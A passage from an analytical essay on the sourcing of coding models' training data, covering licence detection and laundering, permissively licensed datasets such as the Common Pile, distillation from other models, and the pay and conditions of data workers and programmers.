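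The third problem is that the person who uploads a file may not own it. People often copy code into their projects, and sometimes put their own licence on the whole project. BigCode's method is vulnerable to this because it applies the licence it finds in one file to the files around it. If someone pastes a GPL-licensed file into a repository with an MIT notice at the top, the file can enter the dataset as permissively licensed without its author's agreement. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that Hugging Face gives a similar warning about version 3, whose licence labels come from an error-prone automated process.

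### Software Heritage and CodeCommons

BigCode could use the Software Heritage archive because it accepted the archive's conditions. Software Heritage (2025) recalls setting three principles for training on its collection. Trainers must give what they build back to humanity and not monopolise it for private gain. They must identify the initial training data exactly, for example by publishing the archive's identifier for each file. Authors must be able to exclude their code before training.

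Software Heritage regards StarCoder2 as proof that a model can follow these principles. Its main complaint is that other companies each download much the same code from GitHub, which wastes bandwidth and storage, then clean it in their own ways and disclose little. Even projects that try to use correctly licensed code often fail, because licences and origins are hard to identify at this scale.

Software Heritage's *CodeCommons* (2025) describes a two-year project of the same name, funded by the French government, with academic partners in France and Italy. The partners plan to run licence detection on tens of billions of source files and build an attribution graph that links each file to its original repository and authors. They also want to build tools that can compare a model's output with billions of training files, and to test whether smaller, better-documented datasets can compete with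 the huge ones. If the graph works, it should especially help with copied files, because a dataset builder could trace a file back to the person who first published it.

A critic could say that all this makes it easier to use people's code without making it more acceptable. Authors let an archive preserve their work, or didn't notice that it had, and the archive then supplied it for a purpose many of them dislike. The third principle is still an opt-out. arborelia goes further, arguing that an opt-out cannot make up for the lack of a licence.

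BigCode's removal process is a good reason to prefer its practice to Alibaba's, but it does not show that BigCode had permission. Developers whose code is in The Stack can look up their repositories and ask for removal, whereas those whose code went into Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next may never know. This difference matters if, as BigCode's best defence holds, companies will train on public code anyway. Still, doing better than a company that asks nobody is a low standard, and BigCode could have left the unlicensed files out.

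Software Heritage's influence may also be shrinking. Users of The Stack v2 received identifiers and had to fetch the files from the archive, but users of version 3 receive the files from Hugging Face's own crawl.

### The load on other people's servers

Collecting data can itself do harm, even when the data is free to use. Codeberg, a nonprofit association that hosts free software projects, lets anyone copy its code, and a single command will download a whole repository. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026), written by members of the association, describes crawlers that instead try to read every page on the site. These include every filtered view of a project's issue list and every file at every point in the project's history, even when the file has not changed.

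Many of these pages require heavy database queries, which slow the service for everybody. Administrators have to spend time on defences, which sometimes limit or block legitimate users. These problems don't depend on licences. A crawler that collected only MIT-licensed code in this way would put the same burden on volunteers and donors.

Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues blame companies that want to train language models, but do not name any. Their account therefore provides no direct evidence of whether the maker of any particular open model was responsible.

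Makers of open models do crawl the web. Ai2 did so politely to collect PDFs for Olmo 3. BigCode crawled the documentation of popular software packages, as well as sites such as MDN Web Docs and the Linux kernel's documentation, and its description of that crawl does not mention robots.txt. For The Stack v3, Hugging Face downloaded code from hundreds of millions of GitHub repositories, but it took only one snapshot of each default branch, without the history, and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, can afford to run the site. This is very different from what Codeberg describes. Alibaba's report does not explain how the company collected its GitHub data, which runs to September 2025.

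Shared datasets probably reduce the burden of crawling. If fifty teams train on The Stack or Common Crawl, forty-nine of them don't need to run their own crawler. A fully open model can help because developers of later models can reuse its training data, which they can't do with a model that releases only its weights.

### What the courts have decided

Lawsuits over training mostly concern whether it is legal, which is a separate question from whether authors agreed to it.

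The best-known case about code began in November 2022, when a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the coding assistant Copilot. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed most of their claims but allowed a claim for breach of open-source licences to continue. The dismissed claims included one that Copilot unlawfully removes copyright notices, and the programmers appealed that ruling.

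The main rulings on text are two from the same federal court in June 2025. In a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, the American copyright exception that allows some copying without permission, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In a case about Meta's Llama models, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers who sued had not produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that training on protected work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Neither ruling binds other courts.

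A developer who cares about consent can't infer much from either result. Anthropic had bought some of the books it trained on, and Alsup found that use lawful although the authors had never agreed to it. Conversely, a programmer might be happy to have their MIT-licensed library in a training set, and a court might still find that the company broke the licence by leaving out the notice.

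## Can a good coding model be built from permitted data alone?

No model trained on permitted data alone can yet compete with current coding agents. The closest attempt, Comma v0.1, performs about as well as models of the same size from 2023. It is hard to say how much of the gap with current agents comes from restricting the data to what licences permit, because the teams that do this also have less data, smaller budgets and fewer of the newer training methods.

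### How the Common Pile checks licences

Kandpal and colleagues spent two years assembling the Common Pile, the text collection used to train Comma. It holds 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court rulings, old books, wikis and source code. The team counted text as openly licensed if its licence met the Open Knowledge Foundation's Open Definition. This definition allows two common Creative Commons licences: CC BY, which requires credit, and CC BY-SA, which also requires people to share adapted versions on the same terms. It excludes licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. For software, the team used the Blue Oak Council's list of approved licences, which includes the MIT licence.

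Probably few of these authors had language models in mind, but the team points out that most open licences grant rights with wording such as "in all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised". That is a fairly good argument, though wording about new formats may not cover new purposes.

The harder problem is licence laundering, in which someone republishes another person's work under a licence they had no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues accepted a source only when they were confident that the licence came from the copyright holder. On YouTube, where laundering is rampant, they hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish original material and excluded all other videos, whatever their licence labels. For web pages, they searched 52 releases of Common Crawl for Creative Commons markers. Because a marker may cover only one photograph on a page, they checked the thousand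 largest sites by hand and kept 537. They removed wikis full of song lyrics and left out OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research papers, because its licence records are unreliable. They admit that some laundered text probably remains.

The code comes from The Stack v2, but Comma's makers left out the unlicensed files. If a repository had several licences, all of them had to qualify. This fixes the largest flaw in BigCode's filter, but the team relied on BigCode's licence detection and so inherited its mistakes. They then used classifiers to keep well-documented, instructive code in widely used languages, which cut the code from 4.8 terabytes to 260 gigabytes. They added programming questions and answers from Stack Exchange, Python's design documents, and discussions from GitHub. Under GitHub's terms, a comment on a project takes on the project's licence, which people reporting bugs may not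 realise.

Filtering and deduplication reduced the collection from 8 terabytes to 1.8, or roughly 460 billion tokens at the team's ratio of about four bytes per token. To train on 1 trillion tokens, the team repeated many of the better sources six times. For the version trained on 2 trillion, they ran through the whole mix again, and they think a mix designed for the longer run would have worked better.

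### How well Comma writes code

Kandpal and colleagues tested Comma on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. The table gives the percentage of exercises each model solved, counting an exercise as solved if any of ten attempts passed the tests. All the models have about 7 billion parameters, except Qwen3, which has 8 billion.

| Model | Training tokens | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
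| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 19.9 | 27.9 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 27.3 | 33.2 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 27.6 | 33.9 |
| **Comma v0.1-1T** | 1 trillion | 36.5 | 35.5 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 trillion | 18.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 26.1 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 43.1 | 43.8 |
| **Comma v0.1-2T** | 2 trillion | 44.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 94.5 | 67.5 |

Comma does well against models with the same training budget, but this may have more to do with its training mix than with the licences. Source code, GitHub discussions and Stack Exchange make up about a third of Comma's mix, whereas GitHub and Stack Exchange together make up 6.5% of the first Llama's, according to Meta's 2023 paper. So these results are good evidence that permitted data can produce a respectable small coding model, but much weaker evidence that it works as well as unpermitted data.

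The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Comma v0.1 1T and 2T*, called the models "promising". They are promising as a demonstration, but a developer who switched to Comma from a current coding agent would find it far less capable. Qwen3 8B, which is from early 2025 and only slightly larger, solves more than twice as many HumanEval exercises. Today's agents can do much harder work than these exercises. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scores 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, can complete whole tasks on a command line.

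Comma is not equipped for a test like that, because it is a base model with no training in following instructions or using tools. Its makers also trained it on passages of 4,096 tokens, or a few hundred lines of code, while an agent may have to keep track of many files and the output of every command it runs. A developer could use Comma to suggest the rest of a function, but could not expect it to fix a bug from a report.

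Few strong models meet even the much looser standard of having open training data. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) looked at the 50 best performers on EvalPlus, a benchmark that adds more thorough tests to HumanEval and MBPP, and found only two that met it. Both were versions of StarCoder2, which BigCode trained partly on unlicensed files.

### Larger and stricter collections

Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, is bigger than the Common Pile and covers many more languages. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes about 2 trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* (March 2026) reports that the corpus has grown to 2.267 trillion tokens. The newest version dates from October 2026. Much of the text comes from government records and from old books and newspapers. The code, about 283 billion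 tokens, comes from the permissively licensed parts of the first two versions of The Stack.

Pleias was less wary of licence laundering. Its Common Corpus includes papers found through OpenAlex and transcripts of 2 million YouTube videos labelled CC BY, two sources that Kandpal and colleagues rejected as untrustworthy. Two teams that both promise openly licensed data can therefore disagree about whether a particular document qualifies.

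Pleias trained two small models on the corpus, the larger with 1.2 billion parameters. Langlais and colleagues tested them on grammar, story endings and everyday reasoning in several languages, but report no coding scores. They acknowledge that the corpus is only large enough for small models and contains no examples of following instructions. The models were not seriously intended as coding assistants. GENCI (2025), the French agency that provided the supercomputer, presents the resulting Pleias 1.0 family as suited to healthcare, finance and public services, where customers need to know the data's source.

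Later projects have not closed the gap either. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on Common Pile text. It performs well for its size but is weaker than the original Comma models.

The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a mainly Dutch dataset, follows a stricter licence rule. Its rationale is that a model might legally count as a derivative of its training data, in which case a model trained on share-alike text would have to carry share-alike terms. The corpus therefore excludes CC BY-SA text and accepts code under only the four most common open-source licences. This may be legally wise, but it rules out Stack Exchange and the Wikimedia sites, which use CC BY-SA and supply 22% of Comma's training mix.

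### Is the licence to blame?

Testing whether permitted data is worse requires training the same model on different datasets. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this with nine datasets and four model sizes, from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, keeping the architecture, training schedule and evaluation the same. Six of the datasets have mixed or unspecified licences. The other three are the English part of Common Corpus, the Comma training data, and a newer collection called MixtureVitae.

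Common Corpus and Comma trailed every curated mixed-licence dataset at every model size. For the 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 300 billion tokens, the average score over 11 tests of language and reasoning was 0.47 for Common Corpus, 0.50 for Comma and 0.57 for FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Comma therefore did well against Llama partly because those Llama models date from 2023, when model makers were much worse at choosing good web pages than they are now.

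MixtureVitae scored 0.56, almost level with FineWeb-Edu. It ranked eighth of the nine datasets at the smallest model size and fourth at the largest, so a team that tested only the smallest model would have dismissed it.

Nezhurina and colleagues caution that MixtureVitae comes close to FineWeb-Edu almost entirely because of two tests, MMLU (exam questions) and CommonSenseQA. It leads by 0.39 to 0.26 on MMLU and by 0.49 to 0.21 on CommonSenseQA, but FineWeb-Edu leads by 0.64 to 0.59 on the other nine. At this size, the two tests seem to be especially sensitive to whether a model was pretrained on questions with answers and worked reasoning, which MixtureVitae has plenty of. The team concludes that licence status alone does not predict performance, since three permissively licensed datasets performed quite differently, and that what the makers included and how they filtered it also mattered.

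That seems right, but it does not show that a strict licence rule has no drawbacks, because MixtureVitae also has a looser rule. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) call their approach "permissive-first". They include about 11 billion tokens from government websites outside the US federal government, which may be in copyright, and justify this by citing fair use and European exceptions for text mining. They also searched web collections for phrases such as "CC-BY-SA" and excluded pages with phrases such as "all rights reserved". Comma's makers found that this kind of search lets in many pages whose licence covers only part of the content.

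The comparison by Nezhurina and colleagues includes no coding tests, but Nguyen and colleagues ran some on models of the same design. The model trained on MixtureVitae scored 0.32 on HumanEval and 0.38 on MBPP, compared with 0.13 and 0.22 for the one trained on Comma's data and 0.05 on both for the one trained on Common Corpus. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored zero on both, which is unsurprising for a collection of web pages.

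Some of the test problems had leaked into the training data. The MBPP score stayed at 0.38 when the team removed the overlapping problems, so the leak doesn't seem to have inflated it. The team reports no such check for HumanEval, where slightly more documents overlapped.

In a shorter run, removing the web pages from the dataset hardly changed the MBPP score, but removing the instruction, reasoning and mathematics material cut it from 0.34 to 0.14. Much of that material is synthetic, so text written by other models accounts for much of the success of the most successful "permissive" dataset for coding.

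### Letting another model write the data

Synthetic data helps because people publish a lot of code under open licences but rarely publish the reasoning behind it, or transcripts of an assistant fixing someone's program. A strong model can write millions of such examples, and software can discard the ones whose code fails its tests.

The makers of permitted datasets disagree about whether to allow text written by a language model. Comma's makers refuse all such text. Nguyen and colleagues accept it if the model has a permissive licence and started from permissively licensed or public-domain material.

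Some of the datasets they name do not seem to meet their own rule, such as MetaMathQA, whose creators used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a closed model. A more important weakness is that the rule considers only the licence on a model's weights. Alibaba could train a model on any code it liked, and the rule would accept that model as a source if Alibaba released the weights under Apache 2.0.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which presents a language model for Tamil, applies a different rule. The developers let closed models such as Claude and GPT help plan the work, write software and write the user's side of training conversations, but only open-weight models could write the replies that Agaram learns to imitate. When they audited the data behind one version, they found that somebody had rewritten 37 lines in a session with Claude, including some of the replies. Those lines are not in the released model's data.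 They also found a dataset labelled with the GPL whose English original forbids commercial use. This small team was trying to follow its own rule and still found these problems, so larger projects that have never done such an audit probably have similar ones.

Even the stricter datasets rely partly on other models. Comma's makers used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to transcribe 470,000 hours of video, and OpenAI has not released Whisper's training data. This exception seems reasonable because a transcript is still the speaker's words.

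Common Corpus is a less clear-cut case. Pleias repaired badly scanned text with a tool built on Meta's Llama 3, which can rewrite the text on badly damaged pages instead of just correcting it. Llama 3's original licence also barred people from using the model's output to improve other language models.

### Where Olmo 3's teachers learned

Olmo 3 is fully open, so anyone can look up which models generated its training examples. Tracing those sources soon leads to models whose makers disclose much less.

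The Python solutions that Olmo 3 Think was trained to imitate came from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba built on its earlier Qwen2.5. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, but has not published them or a full list of their sources. Its 2024 technical report on Qwen2.5 describes using models from the previous generation, Qwen2, to write some of the mathematics and code data. Outsiders cannot trace where the Qwen2 models' own coding ability came from.

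OpenAI's models also contributed. GPT-4.1 only helped select among QwQ's solutions, but GPT-4o mini wrote some of the training text. OpenAI has not published either model's training data, and the New York Times has sued the company, alleging that it trained models on the newspaper's articles.

Ai2's coding agent, SERA, depends on other companies even more, because its starting weights came from one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

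Ai2 deserves credit for making all of this public. But a developer can read every solution that QwQ generated for Olmo 3 and still not know whose repositories QwQ was trained on.

### Firefly and the dispute over distillation

The same argument arose earlier over image generators. Adobe promoted its generator, Firefly, as a commercially safe alternative to rivals that had scraped the web, because it had trained Firefly mainly on licensed pictures from its Adobe Stock library. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training images were themselves AI-generated, some of them by Midjourney, one of those rivals. They were in the training data because Adobe Stock accepted AI-generated pictures from its contributors.

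Adobe replied that it moderates everything in the library, including the AI-generated pictures, to keep out trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names. This may reassure customers who are afraid of being sued, but it does not address the objection of illustrators whose work Midjourney used for training without asking. The people who uploaded the pictures gave Adobe a licence, but they could not give permission on those illustrators' behalf.

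AI-generated images made up about 5% of Firefly's training data, which was enough to embarrass Adobe because it had made clean data a selling point. AI models generated a far larger share of Olmo 3's post-training data, but Ai2 disclosed this, whereas many of Adobe's customers learned about Firefly's training data from the press.

Distillation has since become a diplomatic issue. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing ones. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique during talks in July. Reuters also quoted an unnamed US official as saying that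 Washington saw it as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models was narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the accusation against Alibaba is right, Olmo 3 could derive indirectly, through Qwen, from closed American models. But the accusation is about companies, and it does not establish how Alibaba made the particular models that Ai2 used.

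When a company distils Claude against Anthropic's terms, the injured party is Anthropic. A developer who is worried about programmers whose code companies took without asking may not feel much sympathy for Anthropic, given how American companies got their own training data. The programmers' complaint is separate from Anthropic's, and would be the same even if every American laboratory had given Alibaba written permission to distil its models.

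### Does a model inherit its teacher's wrongs?

Those who answer no argue that learning from someone's output is ordinary learning. A student who learns to sort a list from a plagiarised textbook has not plagiarised anything. Similarly, QwQ's solution to a Python problem is usually a new piece of text, and nobody owns the techniques in it. Agaram's makers take the related legal view that a model is not a copy or adaptation of the dataset it was trained on, though they accept that this is unsettled. The makers of the GPT-NL corpus planned in case the law does treat a model that way.

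There is also a practical argument against inheritance. People have been pasting ChatGPT's answers into web pages and GitHub discussions since 2022. Comma's makers collected most of their data in late 2024, so it almost certainly contains some of this text despite their rule. If any contact with a model's output passed on the wrong, Comma would be tainted, and so would a human programmer who had read the same pages. That standard would condemn everyone, so it wouldn't help a developer choose a model.

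Some people object to distilling from a model trained on unpermitted data because the company doing it wants the abilities that the teacher got from that data. Suppose a company trains a model on every repository it can find, has it write a billion lines of new code, deletes the model, and then trains a successor on the new code alone. The successor's training data contains no unlicensed files, but it would be odd to say that the programmers' complaint had disappeared, since the company still got everything it wanted from their work. This is much like licence laundering, which Comma's makers worked hard to keep out of their training data.

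The ordinary-learning argument would also remove the reason for seeking "permitted" data. If learning from text is harmless whatever its author would have wanted, then training on GitHub code without asking was harmless too. Someone using the argument to defend a model made from permitted data could reply that Alibaba's licence allows people to use Qwen's output, whereas many programmers never licensed their code. The licence does establish Alibaba's consent, but Alibaba cannot consent on the programmers' behalf.

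Ai2 did not copy the code that Alibaba copied, and it would be unfair to accuse it of doing so. But it still seems misleading to describe a model as built from permitted data if its ability to program came largely from a teacher model that was not. How much this matters depends on how much the teacher contributed. A few pasted ChatGPT answers in Comma's data probably made no difference to how well it writes code. In MixtureVitae, however, the instruction, reasoning and mathematics material accounts for more than half of the MBPP score.

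A maker could try to avoid the issue with reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher to write the solutions. The starting model must solve some problems unaided, or there is nothing to reward. Comma v0.1-2T solves 44% of HumanEval problems within ten attempts each, which is probably enough to begin with easy exercises. The maker would still need a lot of computing power, and either people to write the problems and tests or permission to use existing ones.

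## Who did the human work, and on what terms?

Three groups do the human work behind a coding model. Data workers label text, rank answers and mark material for removal. Skilled programmers write coding tasks and grade the model's attempts. The third group, by far the largest, wrote the code and the answers to programming questions that model makers use as training data. Some of the hired programmers earn over $100 an hour, some data workers earn a dollar or two an hour, and nearly everyone in the third group gets nothing.

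### Labelling, ranking and filtering

The best-known case dates from the making of ChatGPT. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had hired Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, whose Kenyan staff labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI needed the labels to train a filter that would keep such text away from ChatGPT's users. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 after tax, that the $12.50 also covered managers and overheads, and that it offered counselling.

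Conditions in Kenya don't seem to have improved much since. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) describes workers who often earn a few dollars a day. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job impersonating sex chatbots. After some months he had insomnia and post-traumatic stress. Asia is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements.

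Many of the models that developers use for code are general assistants, and their makers need filters against the same material, even though none of this looks much like programming.

Kenyan workers have also organised and gone to court. Problems at Sama in Nairobi led workers to form the African Content Moderators Union in 2023 (Mathenge, *Data Workers Organizing*). Thirty former moderators are suing Meta and Sama's Kenyan company for 3.6 billion shillings (roughly $28 million) over trauma and exploitation (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). More than 100 former workers are seeking accountability (Nabiswa, *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*). These cases are only indirect evidence about AI, since moderating social media is a different job from training a model, but they are relevant because Sama has supplied workers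 to both Meta and OpenAI.

Mathenge's film and Asia's written testimony come from the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces. Such first-hand accounts are valuable in an industry where contracts forbid workers to talk about their jobs, but they cannot show how common an experience is.

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. 26% spent more than eight hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks to appear, and only 30% said they were paid for such time. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would make $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76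 an hour. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites an earlier study that found a similar proportional drop on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where counting unpaid work cut the median wage from $3.76 to $2.83.

People with complaints may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, but AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that workers value how flexible and accessible the work is. That seems believable and compatible with the other findings, since a job that someone can do from home at any hour may be the best one available to a carer or a disabled person and still pay badly.

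### Programmers who write and grade coding tasks

Human work on coding models has shifted towards people who can program. Software can check a model's code by running it, so model makers have less need for people to judge which of two answers looks better. But they need problems the model cannot yet solve and tests that catch wrong solutions. Hashlist, one firm in this business, pays engineers to build an isolated environment, a reference solution and tests for each task.

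The pay is much better. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026), a page on a job board, listed 350 openings on 5 December 2026 at firms such as Turing, AfterQuery and micro1. Rates typically ran from $35 to $140 an hour, with a median of $60. These are advertised rates, not earnings, and the site may earn commission when people sign up. Of the 350 advertisements, 54 stated no hourly rate, and several had been up for nine months. Hashlist pays by the task, and only for tasks it accepts.

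A single firm can employ people on both sides of this divide. On the same board, micro1 offers a senior software engineer $50 to $100 an hour and a general annotator $6 to $10 (AITraining.jobs, *Data Annotator at micro1*). Pay also varies a lot between firms. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which covers roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the typical kind of work.

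Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that Mercor, one of the biggest suppliers of experts, is worth $10 billion and recently raised another $250 million. Its workers complain mostly about insecurity. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work, at Mercor and elsewhere, for an article that Longreads excerpted. They described projects that stopped without warning, software that timed them to the second, and targets so tight that some switched the timer off and kept working unpaid. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta that paid $21 an hour, then invited the thousands of people on it to do the same job for $16 an hour.

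Another contractor, a screenwriter named Fowler whose account was also excerpted on Longreads, was "hired and fired on seven different projects over four different platforms" between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change. It told Dzieza that the work is project-based by nature and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

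Some of these disputes have reached the courts, usually over whether the workers are really independent contractors. This matters because, in California, a company owes contractors no minimum wage, overtime or breaks. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, describes one such case in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*. The plaintiff alleged that Scale AI took screenshots of people's computers, docked their pay when tasks overran and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million to people who had worked for it while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. A court has given the settlement preliminary approval. Morse's *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (2026) reports that Mercor faces a proposed class action in Texas and has asked the judge to send it to arbitration.

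Most of the people who complain in these articles are writers, designers and people in similar fields. Programmers may do better because their skills are in more demand, but good evidence on that is hard to find. Some experts in other fields do well from this work. Dzieza met a playwright making $10,000 a month, and one woman enjoyed her first project, though she later gave up on a badly paid one. A programmer who is paid for only half of the hours set aside for a $60-an-hour job still makes $30 an hour, twice the median in the union's survey, so that programmer's grievance should not be treated as the same as Asia's.

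Dzieza also found that workers usually know the customer only as "the client", and that those who find out its identity are not allowed to tell anyone. A developer therefore cannot learn who worked on a model by asking the workers, and has to get that information from the model's maker.

### What StarCoder paid

BigCode is one of the few makers of a coding model to have published details of the human work behind it. Public code contains names, email addresses and passwords, and BigCode wanted to remove them before training its first large model. To build a detector, it needed examples that people had labelled by hand. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that 1,399 people in 35 countries did the labelling through Toloka, a crowd-work platform. They marked 22,950 items in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each.

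BigCode set the pay at $7.30 an hour, just above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. It opened the job only to people in countries where $7.30 would buy at least as much as $16.50 buys in the United States, which was then the highest minimum wage in any American state. The average worker completed 206 tasks in 3.1 hours and earned about $27, or about $8.70 an hour. This was more than the set rate, perhaps because people worked faster than BigCode had expected.

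BigCode first considered annotation services with salaried staff. According to *BigCode*, the project chose crowd-workers instead because most of the providers it reviewed would not give enough transparency or guarantees about wages. On the freelance platform, it could set the pay rate itself.

This rule is more generous than it might look, but it works partly by excluding people in countries with higher prices. A stricter rule would require paying everyone the American rate in cash. The code of ethics of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, comes close to that. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) summarises the code as saying that data workers should get at least the minimum wage of the country where the data collector is. BigCode's rate meets this standard if the relevant minimum is the US federal one, but not if it is California's.

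Other projects on Toloka have paid far less. *CrossNews-UA* (2025), which compares news stories across languages, matched its pay to Ukraine's minimum wage, then $1.12 an hour. Its workers rated the project 4.98 out of 5 for fairness. StarCoder's workers gave an average of 4.92 when asked whether they would like to join a similar project, though only 519 of the 1,399 completed the survey. The scores were almost the same, although BigCode's hourly rate was more than six times as high. High ratings suggest that people were glad to have the work, but they are a poor guide to whether the pay was fair.

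Decent pay would have been affordable. At these averages, the whole job took around 4,300 hours and cost about $38,000 in wages. Paying everyone $16.50 an hour in cash would have raised the wage bill to roughly $72,000, which is little compared with the millions that a large training run can cost.

Small academic studies often disclose how much they paid people and how fast those people worked. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) paid people €14 an hour to score pairs of programs, at about 90 pairs an hour, and about €15 an hour to explain their preferences, at six pairs an hour. Meta disclosed no such figures for Llama 2, and the usual openness standards don't require them.

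### Volunteers and salaried staff

Some open projects have avoided crowd-work. OpenAssistant, which the German nonprofit LAION organised, recruited more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote and ranked 161,443 messages in 35 languages. LAION published the result in 2023. Aya, a project of the Canadian company Cohere's research arm, collected about 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages from about 3,000 people in 119 countries. For Dolly, also from 2023, the software company Databricks asked its own employees. More than 5,000 of them wrote about 15,000 examples, and the 20 most productive won prizes.

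Dolly is the simplest case. The people who wrote its answers were salaried employees, presumably well paid, who spent a little time on an unusual task. They may have found it awkward to refuse a request from their boss, but writing a few answers is a small burden. Few model makers could copy the method at scale, however, and none of Dolly's seven task categories was programming.

It is less clear whether volunteering is better than low pay. OpenAssistant volunteers knew what the work was for, could stop at any time without losing money they needed for rent, and could download the finished dataset. Sama's workers had none of these advantages. If the worry about data work is that poverty pushes people into jobs they would otherwise refuse, volunteering largely avoids that problem.

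If every model maker switched to volunteers, Kenyan data workers who need the money would lose their wages. They would no longer have to do the work, but many of them could already resign, and they want better pay and conditions. Volunteering also favours people with spare time. In OpenAssistant's own survey of 226 contributors, 89% were men and the median age was 26, so the model learned from the preferences of a narrow group.

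It also matters who benefits. LAION gave its dataset away. Cohere, which is a business, also released the Aya data and the first Aya model for anyone to use, but it put later Aya models under a licence that forbids commercial use. Volunteers may be happy with that, provided they knew. Volunteering seems better than low pay when the task is harmless, the purpose is clear and the results are open to everyone. It seems worse than paying people properly for labelling violent or sexual material, or for steady work that a company depends on.

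### When models do the ranking

Makers of current open models often use neither volunteers nor crowd-workers for the ranking stage. For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 used a pair of Qwen models, and tests for code, so people may have done the work earlier, when those models were made. Outsiders cannot tell how many people, if any, Alibaba employed to write and rank answers for Qwen. Nor can they tell whether the labels from Nairobi contributed to GPT-4o mini, which wrote some of Olmo 3's training text.

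Automatic tests also involve human work. Programmers who maintain a project write some of them, and contractors at firms like Hashlist write others. When another model writes the tests, the question of who trained that model comes up again.

The human work behind filters is easy to overlook because it is small and happens early. For BigCode, 1,399 crowd-workers on Toloka labelled 12,000 files, and the detector trained on their labels could then be run over a training set of about 306 million files. BigCode reused the detector for StarCoder2. In 2024 it also made a version of StarCoder2 that follows instructions, using only examples that the model had written itself and checked by running them. No teacher model or human ranker took part, but the model still depended on the Toloka workers' labelling. In this case, a developer can find out what those workers earned.

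Replacing people with models reduces the new data work that each release needs, which is an improvement if the work is harmful. A maker that says "we used no human annotators" may be telling the truth about its own project, but the statement doesn't cover the human work behind the earlier models and filters.

### Paying the people who wrote the code

Unlike data workers, who earn a wage they can dispute, most programmers whose repositories are used as training data are paid nothing for that use. Several people have proposed ways to pay them.

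One option is to pay people when a model reproduces their work. *BigCode* suggests that tools like its code-matching search engine might one day help share revenue with the code's authors. This would reward people for distinctive code that a model copies closely, but most of what a model learns from a repository never reappears in recognisable form.

Another option is to bargain collectively. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Dzieza interviewed, thinks that people who produce data may need organisations like unions, so that companies cannot play sellers off against each other. Without one, the money tends to go to whoever hosts the work. In 2024, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, agreed to supply its content to OpenAI. The people who had written the answers got no share of the money. Some tried to delete their answers in protest, but the site restored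 them.

The most ambitious proposal is to treat training data as labour that somebody should have paid for. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data* (2025), Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel estimated that paying people to write the training sets of 64 models from scratch, even at low wages, would cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training the models.

Suppose that Ai2 had set aside a sum for authors equal to the $2.75 million price of Olmo 3's main run, and divided it according to how much each kind of text contributed to the training mix:

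1. GitHub code made up 6.89% of the mix, so programmers would share about $189,500.
2. The code came to 137 billion tokens before repetition, so the rate would be about $1.38 per million tokens.
3. A library of 50,000 lines, at ten tokens a line, has 500,000 tokens and would earn 69 cents.
4. A maintainer who wrote 60% of that library would receive 41 cents.

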